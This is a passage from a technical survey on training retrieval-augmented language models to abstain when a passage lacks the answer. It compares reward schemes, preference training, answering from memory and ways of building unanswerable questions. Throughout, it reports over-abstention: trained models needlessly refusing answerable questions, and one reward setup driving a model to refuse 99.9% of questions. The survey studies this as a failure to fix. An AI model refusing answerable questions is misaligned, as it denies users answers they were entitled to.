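| 10% | 10.9% | 52.5% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 13.1% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 10.7% | 50.5% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

With 30% unanswerable questions, the same algorithm produced either a model that refused half the time or one that almost never refused, depending on where training started. These rates include refusals after the search had failed, so they don't measure over-abstention alone. But the model trained from scratch lost about 17 points of correct answers, so many of its refusals must have been unnecessary.

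Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried paying a fixed reward for every refusal, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. From scratch, a reward of only 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions. The likely reason is that GRPO, the algorithm they used, divides each reply's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight replies with seven wrong answers and one refusal that earns *r*. The refusal's relative score is

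(*r* − *r*/8) / (*r*√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.6

When a group contains no correct answer, the size of the refusal reward *r* cancels out, so a tiny reward pushes the model towards refusal as hard as a large one. A model that starts out weak produces many such groups. After supervised fine-tuning, even a reward of 0.2 led to only 23.9% refusals.

To fix this, they reduced the reward for refusing questions the model can usually answer. They measured the model's success rate *p* on each question beforehand and set the basic reward for refusing at 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question the model gets right a quarter of the time, the reward is 0.75 at γ = 1 but only 0.24 at γ = 0.2. They lowered the reward further when the model refused more of a batch than expected.

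With γ = 0.2, after supervised fine-tuning, adjusting the reward to each question reduced wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9% and correct answers only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers (27.3%) but fewer correct ones (48.8%).

### Refusals on unfamiliar questions

Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) measured needless refusals directly in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on BeerQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages. They made unanswerable versions by replacing all the supporting documents with distractors, and answerable versions by mixing supporting documents with distractors.

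Their basic reward gives a bonus for the right reply, including a justified refusal, and an equal penalty for any other reply. A wrong answer and a needless refusal therefore receive the same penalty, as in the harsher PFaithBench reward, so a model that reads poorly gets the highest reward by refusing often.

The full method, RSRR, adds a relevance reward. A separate ranking model scores how relevant the model's written reasoning and each document are to the question. The reward is the reasoning's score minus the highest document score, so it is positive only if the reasoning is more relevant than any single document. This encourages the model to combine several documents. The table averages four test sets with equal weight.

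| Training | Wrong refusals, evidence only | Wrong refusals, with distractors | Correct refusals, no evidence | Correct answers, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 17.0% | 62.7% | 43.3% |
| Plain RL | 35.9% | 46.9% | 94.6% | 48.5% |
| RSRR | 28.2% | 36.3% | 90.3% | 54.4% |

The relevance reward removed about a third of the increase in wrong refusals (30% of it with the evidence alone, 35% with distractors), but the model also made fewer correct refusals. The reward improved the answers both with the evidence alone and with distractors (from 44.1% to 53.5%).

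The averages combine very different results for familiar and unfamiliar questions. On BeerQA, the source of the training data, wrong refusals rose only from 7.5% to 11.4% with plain RL and to 8.8% with RSRR when the context contained just the evidence. On StrategyQA, which the model had not trained on, they rose from 9.2% to 64.2% with plain RL and to 54.6% with RSRR. Results on two biomedical test sets fell in between.

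StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps of reasoning. Rajapakse and de Rijke note that its documents don't always express the evidence directly, so a cautious model withholds valid answers. This is like refusing to give Harrow Bridge's opening year because the passage mentions only the anniversary. With distractors added, the plainly trained model refused 92.1% of the answerable StrategyQA questions, almost as high as its 99.4% refusal rate when the evidence was missing.

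### Trust-Align and preference training

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built 19,000 pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, for a preference-training method called Trust-Align. They made the insufficient contexts by picking documents that resembled the supporting ones but did not support an answer, not by deleting evidence.

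For these insufficient contexts, the preferred reply was a refusal. For sufficient ones, it was an answer that GPT-4 assembled from known facts and citations. The rejected replies were errors made by a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. Song and colleagues chose the pairs from a pool that included 13,067 answers that should have been refusals and 8,786 needless refusals. If the final selection kept that imbalance, the model saw about three pairs that discouraged answering for every two that discouraged refusing.

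Song and colleagues also compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning on their data, using nine models and three tests. On a score that combines how well a model answers answerable questions and refuses unanswerable ones, preference training scored higher in 17 of the 27 comparisons and supervised fine-tuning in 10, mostly by small margins. On one test, ASQA, preference training reduced the share of questions answered in seven of the nine models, so it doesn't seem to fix over-abstention.

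Trust-Align's own results show that trained models refuse many answerable questions. The ASQA test has 948 questions, and 610 can be answered from the supplied documents. The Trust-Align version of Qwen2.5-3B answered 49.5% of the 948, or about 469. Even if all of those were answerable, it refused at least 141 answerable questions, or 23%. The same calculation for another test, ELI5, gives at least 35%.

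### DeclineCraft: along the trade-off or beyond it?

Thakur and colleagues tested the released 3B and 7B versions of Trust-Align on their Minecraft questions. They also tested *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3B model trained largely on questions with missing information rather than on deleted passages. They compared each model with the Qwen2.5 model it came from. The table's attempt rates for the two base models are calculated from their reported accuracies.

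| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B refused were not unusually hard. Other models averaged 65.7% on them, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B's base model averaged 43.2% on the refused questions, so refusing them lost many correct answers.

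Unlike Trust-Align's training, this test also accepts answers from memory, but that difference can explain only a small part of the refusals. The search missed the right passage for 63 of the 700 answerable questions (9%). Even if the model refused all 63, it also refused 332 questions for which the search had found the right passage.

Thakur and colleagues compared the trained models with a *trade-off frontier*. For any attempt rate, the frontier is the highest rate of correct abstention reached by another model that attempted at least that share of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of answerable ones. All three trained models lie on or near the frontier. Trust-Align rises above it only at attempt rates lower than any other model's, and by less than the margin of error. Thakur and colleagues therefore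 conclude that such training moves models along the trade-off rather than beyond it.

That holds for the best systems, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and other strong models set the frontier, which is a demanding standard for a small model. The trained models did learn something compared with their own starting points. If Qwen2.5-3B had refused at random until it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, its correct abstention would have reached about 71%, well short of Trust-Align's 89.3%. For the 7B model, random refusals would have given about 81%, compared with the actual 89.7%.

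Abstain-R1 is better evidence that training can improve on the base model's trade-off, though part of its gain comes from its prompt template. The template alone brings Qwen2.5-3B to 75.7% correct abstention and 75.9% attempts at answerable questions. Training then raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by less than 3. A stronger model without such training still has a slightly better trade-off.

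GRACE offers the strongest evidence against Thakur and colleagues' conclusion. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on Trust-Align's data, and that model recognised 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones correctly. The same model trained with GRACE recognised 66.2% of the unanswerable questions and answered 91.6% of the answerable ones correctly. Every answerable question in this test came with its evidence, so the dispute over memory doesn't affect these results.

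But GRACE had the advantage of training on HotpotQA, while Trust-Align's data came from other question sets and taught a different style of answer. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used HotpotQA to evaluate a model trained on a different dataset. It answered 90.9% of the answerable questions correctly and recognised 59.3% of the unanswerable ones. Untrained Qwen3-4B, with three worked examples in its prompt, scored about the same (89.5% and 60.8%), so the benefit of training did not carry over to HotpotQA.

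GRACE therefore shows that training can improve the trade-off on familiar material. RSRR does little harm on BeerQA and a lot on StrategyQA, which fits the same explanation. The fairest test of whether GRACE moves a model beyond the frontier would be to run it on the Minecraft questions, which nobody has done yet.

### What each error costs

A model that refuses too much for one use may be right for another. Let *u* be the share of unanswerable questions in use, and let *k* be the cost of an unsupported answer, counting a needless refusal as 1. The expected cost per question is

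*u* × *k* × (over-answering rate) + (1 − *u*) × (over-abstention rate)

Rajapakse and de Rijke's three versions of Llama-3.2-3B can serve as three operating points. Treating every failure to refuse without evidence as an unsupported answer, and using the wrong-refusal rates for contexts with the evidence only, 1,000 questions of which 100 are unanswerable produce these errors:

| Training | Unsupported answers | Needless refusals | Cost at *k* = 2 | Cost at *k* = 20 |
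|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 89 | 164 | 836 |
| RSRR | 10 | 254 | 273 | 448 |
| Plain RL | 5 | 323 | 334 | 431 |

If visitors want to know when Harrow Bridge opened, a wrong year does little harm, and *k* might be 2. The untrained model then does best, because the trained ones refuse so many questions that the text answers. If lorry drivers want to know the bridge's weight limit, *k* might be 20 or more, and plain RL does slightly better than RSRR.

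The share of unanswerable questions matters just as much. Setting the costs of two models equal gives the value of *k* at which one overtakes the other:

| Unanswerable share, *u* | Untrained model cheapest | RSRR cheapest | Plain RL cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | *k* below 6.0 | 6.0 to 16 | above 16 |
| 30% | *k* below 1.5 | 1.5 to 4.2 | above 4.2 |
| 50% | *k* below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 | above 1.8 |

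This calculation leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. Including them would favour RSRR over the untrained model, since RSRR answers more questions correctly and fewer wrongly when the passage contains the evidence.

A developer can also build the trade-off between answering and abstaining into training. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a fixed reward for abstaining as the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question to a person. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and the handover *r*, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds *r*. However, the collapse at a reward of 0.05 suggests that training can go wrong even when *r* is set to a sensible value.

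A model may also refuse answerable questions because evidence was missing more often in training than it is in use. PFaithBench's results favoured an even split of answerable and unanswerable examples, but a model trained on that split learns to estimate as if half of all passages lack the answer. Suppose it gives a passage a 40% chance of containing the answer, which is odds of 2 to 3. If only 10% of passages in use lack the answer, and passages otherwise resemble those in training, the correct odds are nine times higher, at 6 to 1, or an 86% chance. The model will still refuse if it keeps its training threshold of one half, because its own estimate is only 40%. A developer who knows roughly how often the search fails could avoid that refusal without retraining, by correcting the model's estimates before applying the threshold.

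## Should a model answer from memory when the passage is silent?

If a developer deletes the opening year from a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge and trains the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for it, the model learns to withhold a fact it could almost certainly give from memory. Most questions in public datasets are about real people and places, so this can happen often.

The wording of the target response is part of the problem. If a model is trained to reply "I don't know," that reply is false whenever the model can recall the answer. "The passage does not say" is true either way, and the model could follow it with an answer from memory, but a developer still has to decide whether it should.

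### Four cases, four policies

A question falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the passage contains the answer and whether the model can recall it. The table gives the target reply for each case under four policies.

| In the context? | In memory? | Strict grounding | Fall back on memory | Two separate answers | Refuse only if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer | Same answer twice | Answer |
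| Yes | No | Answer | Answer | Same answer twice | Answer |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Answer from memory | "Unanswerable", plus an answer from memory | Answer from memory |
| No | No | Refuse | The model's best guess | "Unanswerable", plus an answer from memory | Refuse |

The policies differ only when the passage lacks the answer, which is the case that deleting the evidence creates. Pairing every edited passage with a plain refusal trains the model toward strict grounding, whether or not the developer intended it.

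Tests also differ on whether a model may answer from memory. The prompt in *RefusalBench* (2025) forbids "any external knowledge or prior training", while the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues allows both.

### How often memory is right

Joren and colleagues found that large models answer correctly 35–62% of the time when the context is insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, sorted the contexts in three of their datasets into sufficient and insufficient, and people sorted those in a fourth, smaller set. The table gives the share of correct answers among questions with insufficient contexts.

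| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | Human-labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% | 9.6% |

On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient to answer the question. GPT-4o correctly answered 83.4% of the questions with sufficient contexts and about 71% of all questions. If it had refused whenever the context was insufficient, it would have correctly answered only about 37% of all questions.

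The results on the human-labelled set are much less favourable. It contains only 52 questions with insufficient contexts, and Joren and colleagues deliberately made it hard by including passages closely related to the question. When the models answered these questions instead of abstaining, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right about 19% of the time and GPT-4o about 60%.

Correct answers don't all come from memory, either. Joren and colleagues still found many after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any passage. A model can guess when a question has only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. Other questions need one fact from the passage and another from memory. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses, and the model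 has to recall the role. The four cases leave out such combinations because they treat the passage and memory as sources that each either contain the whole answer or don't.

Joren and colleagues advise against refusing every time the context is insufficient. They used a simple statistical model to predict errors from whether the context is sufficient and how confident the language model is in its answer. The system abstains when the predicted risk of error is too high. For the same share of questions answered, adding the sufficiency signal raised accuracy by up to about 10 points over confidence alone, though it made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

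The measured effect of a strict instruction can also depend on how researchers extract answers from the replies. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) measured how accuracy changes when the prompt tells models to use only the supplied context, in this case facts from a knowledge graph. The instruction lowered accuracy by 4.5 points under one extraction method and raised it by 3.9 points under another applied to the same replies. Both results were statistically significant, so more data would not have settled which was right.

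### What strict grounding protects

A reader can check a grounded answer against the passage, but an answer from memory comes with no source. If the model presents it as though the passage supported it, the reader has no reason to check it elsewhere. Some remembered facts also go out of date. The year the Golden Gate Bridge opened is fixed, but a model asked for the toll may give one that has changed since its training ended.

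Strict grounding also makes it easier to find out why a system failed. If a model may use only the passages, the developer can infer from a refusal that the search probably missed something. If the model fills the gap from memory, the failed search goes unnoticed until the model remembers something wrongly. *MemoReason* (2026) compared factual documents with fictitious versions and found a hint that models answer more readily when the evidence is missing from a factual document than from a fictitious one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

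### KAFT: falling back on memory

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, trained models to put a relevant context first, then their memory, and an irrelevant context last. They called the method knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the trained one, *q* the question and *c* the context, the targets are

*M*′(*c* + *q*) = the answer in the context, if *c* is relevant

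*M*′(*c* + *q*) = *M*(*q*), if *c* is irrelevant

The second approach uses whatever the original model answers without a passage as the target, whether or not that answer is right. Li and colleagues therefore had to ask each model every question first and build a separate training set for each one. The targets also include a label, either "(from context)" or "(irrelevant context)". Other examples replace the answer in the passage with a false one, to teach the model to follow the passage even when it contradicts the model's memory.

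Li and colleagues found that models learn to ignore passages when the training target is the correct answer even for irrelevant passages. They gave models passages with a false answer inserted and measured how often the reply followed the passage. None of the versions in this comparison had trained on such altered passages. Most question-answering data effectively trains models to ignore passages in this way, because search results often lack the answer and nobody changes the target.

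| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as target, even if the context is irrelevant | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT targets, relevance judged by searching for the answer | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT targets, stricter check of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| Same, without the noisiest dataset | 52% | 69% |

The gains came from removing examples whose target the passage didn't support, which is another reason to check the answerable examples in deletion training.

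The evidence that KAFT models use memory well is weaker. Li and colleagues tested them on unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and counted a reply as a success if fewer than half of its words appeared in the passage. PaLM 540B scored 1.6 times as high after KAFT as before, but a reply can meet this criterion without being true. For example, one question asks how British art survived in Normandy, and the passage is about Norman art in Britain. The KAFT model replied "In museums (irrelevant context)", which counts as a success but is only a plausible guess. When memory fails too, KAFT's only training target is whatever the original model replied.

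### DisentQA: one answer from each source

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models to give two answers in a single reply, one from the context and one from memory. For the Golden Gate passage without its date, the target would be "unanswerable" from the context and "1937" from memory.

They built the training data from Natural Questions in four forms: the original passage, a passage with the answer replaced, an empty passage and a random one. The empty and random passages both have "unanswerable" as the context answer. The results for the 11-billion-parameter model show that the forms depend on each other:

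| Training data | Context answer correct, original passage | Follows altered passage | "Unanswerable" for random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages, one answer | 79.3% | 66.8% | not trained |
| Original, empty and random, two answers | 80.2% | 64.6% | 35.6% |
| All four forms, two answers | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

A model trained without the altered passages still gave a context answer for nearly two thirds of new random passages, even though its training included over 85,000 random passages labelled "unanswerable". In those failures its context answer matched its memory answer, so it had often copied the answer from memory. The altered passages stopped this copying because they are the only examples in which the passage and memory lead to different answers. This suggests that developers should combine deletions with altered passages if they want a model to distinguish what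 a passage says from what it remembers.

The model's answers from memory were mostly wrong. When the passage was empty, 31.1% were correct, slightly more than the 27.7% for a model trained to answer without passages. On questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, only 7.4% were correct, so many of the correct answers were probably repeated from that data.

The training target for the memory answer is always the dataset's correct answer, whether or not the model knew it before training, so the model never learns to leave that answer blank. Random passages are much easier to reject than passages with the evidence deleted, since they have nothing to do with the question. Aharoni and colleagues call their unanswerable examples a proof of concept and propose more distracting ones.

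### Divide-Then-Align: refusing only when both sources fail

KAFT and DisentQA both produce an answer in the fourth case, when neither source has one. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, reserved refusals for that case. Their method, DTA, first has to sort the training questions:

1. The model answers each question several times without passages. If the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold, the answer counts as being in memory.
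2. GPT-4o judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer. In a check of 100 examples it agreed with human annotators on 93%, compared with 76% for a search for the answer string.
3. Each case gets its own pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

In three of the four cases, the preferred reply is the correct answer, and "I don't know" is among the rejected replies. When only memory has the answer, the rejected replies also include errors that the model made after reading unhelpful passages. When neither the passage nor memory has the answer, the preferred reply is a refusal, and even the correct answer is rejected. *ERA* (2026) uses the same four cases and also rejects the correct answer in the last one, to discourage lucky guesses. For questions like the one about *Claudine's Return*, this rule could punish a model for properly combining the passage with its memory.

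The sorting also shows roughly how many answers strict grounding would forgo. Among questions whose passages lacked the answer, Llama-2-7B had the answer in memory for 18%, Llama-3-8B for 28% and Llama-2-13B for 32%. This share varied more by type of question than by model. For Llama-2-7B, it was 24% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 3% on Natural Questions.

Sun and colleagues applied DTA to RAAT, a version of Llama-2-7B that earlier researchers had trained to answer despite unhelpful passages and that never abstained. They also trained versions that sorted questions by the context alone, which is strict grounding, or by memory alone. Converted to counts per 1,000 questions, their published rates give:

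| Training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT, before DTA | 462 | 538 | 0 |
| DTA, both sources | 419 | 221 | 360 |
| Context only | 325 | 192 | 483 |
| Memory only | 215 | 289 | 496 |

DTA removed 317 wrong answers and 43 correct ones. Withholding 360 answers at random would have removed about 166 correct ones, so the training taught the model something about which questions to refuse. The context-only version made 29 fewer errors than DTA but also gave 94 fewer correct answers.

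Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. DTA then has the highest total for any *k* between about 0.14 and 1.9. Below that range, never abstaining scores highest, and above it, refusing every question does. The context-only version is never the best choice, provided that errors are equally harmful under every policy. The strongest defence of strict grounding is that they aren't, because a reader with the passage at hand can catch some of them.

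DTA still lowered accuracy on questions that only one source could answer, from 76.3% to 68.9% when that source was the model's memory and from 61.7% to 52.8% when it was the passages. The results also depended heavily on the share of refusals in the training data. Accuracy, counting proper refusals as correct, was 61.6% with 50% refusals, 64.1% with 70% and 51.1% with 90%. An even split worked best in PFaithBench's experiments, but DTA may have needed more refusals because it started from a model that never refused.

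### R-Tuning and in-context fine-tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on the questions it gets wrong, without taking the passage into account. The main version keeps the answers and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" instead of using refusals as targets. Both approaches teach the model the limits of its memory, but a retrieved passage can supply the facts it has learned to doubt or decline to give.

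Zhou and colleagues compared the version with refusals to four kinds of in-context fine-tuning, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The four kinds differ in the passages they put into the training prompts:

- **Unhelpful passages only.** The target is the answer if the model knows it, and a refusal if not.
- **Helpful passages only.** The target is always the answer.
- **Both in one prompt.** The target is always the answer.
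- **Mixture.** This combines the examples from the first and third kinds.

The test gave each model either ten unhelpful passages or nine unhelpful passages and one helpful one. "Overall" counts both correct answers and proper refusals. A needless refusal here means declining a question the model could answer from memory. "Recalled" is the share of questions the model could answer from memory that it still answered correctly, and "used" is the share of helpful passages from which it correctly answered a question it couldn't answer from memory.

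| Training | Ten unhelpful: overall | Needless refusals | Recalled | One helpful: overall | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 35.5% | 19.1% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| R-Tuning | 45.7% | 67.8% | 13.8% | 83.0% | 68.2% |
| Unhelpful only | 62.0% | 27.0% | 63.2% | 78.7% | 59.1% |
| Helpful only | 40.0% | 0% | 65.8% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| Both in one prompt | 43.0% | 0% | 69.1% | 82.0% | 69.6% |
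| Mixture | 46.0% | 2.0% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 70.3% |

Unhelpful passages reduce how much a model recalls from memory, even before any refusal training. The untrained model recalled 57.9% of the answers with no passages, but only 19.1% with ten unhelpful ones. R-Tuning lowered recall in both conditions, to 44.4% without passages. All four kinds of in-context fine-tuning raised recall in both conditions.

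Two of the rows show no needless refusals because those models never refused anything in this test. The mixture refused only 6% of questions. Among the in-context methods, only training on unhelpful passages produced a substantial number of proper refusals. The model trained this way declined 54.1% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 65.1% for R-Tuning and 25.7% for the untrained model.

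This version comes closest to deletion training with targets adjusted for memory. Its training data contained no helpful passages and, as one would expect, it used them less than any other version did, refusing 23% of questions even when one was present. The mixture was meant to fix this by adding helpful passages, but it nearly eliminated refusals. Zhou and colleagues didn't search for an intermediate proportion of helpful passages, so a better mixture may exist.

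They also tried making this decision after training. A program measures how much the model's sampled answers vary without passages, and how that variation changes when the passages are added. It then infers whether memory or the passages can support an answer, and allows a refusal only if neither can. Compared with a simple uncertainty threshold, this method raised the unhelpful-only model's overall score from 67.3% to 72.9% with ten unhelpful passages, and lowered needless refusals from 46.2% to 17.6%. The method requires repeated sampling, both with and without the passages.

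### False answers that rest on real associations

All these methods assume that a model, or the program around it, can tell when the model's memory is reliable. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found an important exception in false answers that draw on real associations. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often occur together in its training text. A wrong birthplace for an obscure person usually has no such association behind it.

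To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as *associated* if the predictions changed more than was typical for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Classifiers using the model's internal activations separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of up to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The best score for associated errors was 0.69.

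Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions with one kind of error while keeping its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. These are the refusal rates on new questions:

| Trained to refuse | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | not reported in the text |

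After training on unassociated errors, the model refused questions that tend to produce associated errors about as often as questions it could answer correctly. Training directly on associated errors hardly helped. The prompts contained no passages, but the result matters for any policy of answering from memory when the passage lacks the answer, because a passage with its evidence deleted often still names a well-known subject. Associated errors made up 14% of replies about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

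### When an answer from memory beats a refusal

Let *p* be the probability that the answer from memory is right. With the values used above, answering is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average and refusing is worth nothing, so answering is better when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*), or equivalently *k* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

Some of the results above give a rough idea of how large *k* can be before a refusal becomes the better choice:

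| Answers | Share correct, *p* | Highest acceptable *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, human-labelled insufficient contexts | 19% | 0.24 |
| DisentQA, memory answer with an empty passage | 31% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, human-labelled insufficient contexts | 60% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, if it refused every unassociated error | 71% | 2.5 |
| Same, most popular subjects only | 79% | 3.7 |

The last two rows assume a filter that removes every unassociated error and keeps every correct answer, which is better than any refusal training in that study achieved. Even so, an answer from memory would be worth giving only if the harm from a mistake were less than two and a half to four times the benefit of a correct answer. That may be true for the year a bridge opened, but not for its weight limit.

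A label such as "not in the passage, from memory" changes the calculation because it tells the reader what to check. Suppose checking costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the errors. The remaining cost of an error is *K* = *k*(1 − *d*). If a refusal is also worth something, say *r*, because it prompts another search, then the labelled answer is better when

*p* > (*K* + *c* + *r*) / (1 + *K*)

With *k* = 20, an unlabelled answer has to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth giving. If the label leads readers to catch nine errors out of ten but lowers the answer's value by 0.1, *K* is 2 and the threshold drops to 70%. It rises to 87% if a refusal would start a second search worth 0.5, so a system that can search again should refuse more readily than one whose refusal leaves the reader with nothing. The label helps only if readers act on it. For facts that change, *p* has to account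 for the chance that memory is out of date.

This suggests two kinds of target for deleted contexts. If the model reliably gives the right answer without a passage, the target could be "The passage does not say. From memory, 1937." If it doesn't, the target should remain a plain refusal. GRACE allows replies of the first kind but gives no reward for the remembered answer. KAFT, DisentQA, DTA and the in-context methods used empty, random, retrieved or human-written unanswerable contexts, so none shows how well a model would learn this distinction from passages with only the evidence deleted.

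## How does deletion compare with generated alternatives?

Deleting evidence changes the passage but not the question. Researchers also make unanswerable examples by changing the question until the passage no longer answers it, or by pairing the question with a different passage. The table shows these methods applied to the Harrow Bridge passage, whose full version gives the opening year, the ferry the bridge replaced and the anniversary in 1986.

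| Method | Question | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | When did Harrow Bridge open? | The bridge passage without either date |
| Question written by a person | When did the ferry start running? | Full |
| Question from a trained generator | When did Harrow Bridge never open? | Full |
| Antonym swap | When did Harrow Bridge close? | Full |
| Entity swap | What opened in 1986? (originally "in 1936") | Full |
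| Masked words refilled | When did Harrow Bridge flood? | Full |
| Question written by a language model | How much was the toll on Harrow Bridge in 1936? | Full |
| Random passage | When did Harrow Bridge open? | A paragraph about an opera singer |
| Retrieved passage | When did Harrow Bridge open? | A paragraph about another bridge over the Senn |
| Passage written by a language model | When did Harrow Bridge open? | "Large crowds came to see Harrow Bridge open, and the town still talks about that day." |

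Most experiments comparing these methods date from 2018 to 2024 and used small models, many of which could only mark a stretch of the passage as the answer or report that there was none. Their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the experiments still help show which shortcuts models learn from each kind of data.

### Shortcuts that each method leaves open

With paired examples, a model that reads only the question cannot tell which reply is right, as the earlier loss calculation showed. A model that reads only the passage may do better, because deletion can leave a noticeable gap or make the text shorter.

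Changing the question moves the possible clue from the passage to the question. Each passage appears with both an answerable and an unanswerable question, so a model can't tell which is which from the passage alone, but it may be able to from odd wording in the question, such as "When did Harrow Bridge never open?" Random pairing blocks both shortcuts, since every question and every passage also appears in an answerable pair, but a model can then succeed just by checking whether the question and the passage are about the same subject.

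Deletion can block the passage-only shortcut too, if each passage serves two questions. Suppose one copy of the bridge passage lacks the dates and another lacks the ferry:

| | Passage without the dates | Passage without the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| When did Harrow Bridge open? | Refuse | "1936" |
| What did Harrow Bridge replace? | "A ferry" | Refuse |

Each question and each edited passage appears once with an answer and once with a refusal, so the right reply depends on both the question and the passage. Such sets are easy to build because many reading datasets already have several questions per paragraph. But the passage without the dates contains no year, so a model could still learn to refuse "when" questions whenever it finds no year.

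### Questions written by people

SQuAD 2.0 addressed that weakness. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes how paid workers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. "When did the ferry start running?" meets both conditions, because the bridge passage mentions the ferry and 1936 looks like an answer. Roughly half of the wrong answers that models and people gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched these plausible answers.

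In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues found 24 that asked for something the paragraph did not imply. Another 69 altered a detail, for example with a negation, an antonym, a different name or date, or a condition that nothing in the paragraph met. The other seven were actually answerable. So only about a quarter of the dataset's unanswerable questions resemble what deletion produces, and most of the rest test whether a model detects a mismatch between the question and the text.

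Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could produce examples as hard as the human-written ones. One method paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared many of their words. Another used fixed rules to swap names, numbers and antonyms in the questions. The researchers trained and tested three models on each kind of data and scored them with F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one and gives full marks for refusing an unanswerable question. The best model scored 83.0 with the word-overlap paragraphs, 89.6 with the rule-based questions and 67.6 with the human-written ones.

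The researchers concluded that automatic examples are much easier to detect. Each model was tested on the kind of example it had trained on, so the experiment measures how hard each kind is, but not how well training on one kind prepares a model for another.

Human writing is also expensive. The workers earned $10.50 an hour and had about seven minutes to write up to five questions per paragraph, so each question cost at least 25 cents.

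The workers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions saw answerable questions about the same paragraph and often adapted them. *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) matched 20,240 of the unanswerable questions, about 41% of those in the public data, with answerable ones, and the two questions in a pair differed by 3.5 edits on average. Majmudar and Filatova, who delete a single line from each puzzle, describe earlier tests, including SQuAD 2.0, as building unanswerable items independently of any answerable counterpart, which is too strong for SQuAD 2.0.

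### Questions edited by a program

Zhu and colleagues used most of these pairs to train a generator that turns an answerable question into an unanswerable one. It produced 69,090 new questions, which they added to the SQuAD 2.0 training data for the language model BERT. They compared this generator with a simpler one, with rule-based swaps, and with similar questions retrieved from other articles. Three people judged a sample from each method except the rule-based swaps.

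| Added questions | Judged unanswerable | Relatedness (1 to 3) | Gain in F1, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from other articles | 96% | 1.52 | 0.4 |
| Rule-based swaps | Not judged | Not judged | 1.1 |
| Simpler generator | 62% | 2.88 | 0.8 |
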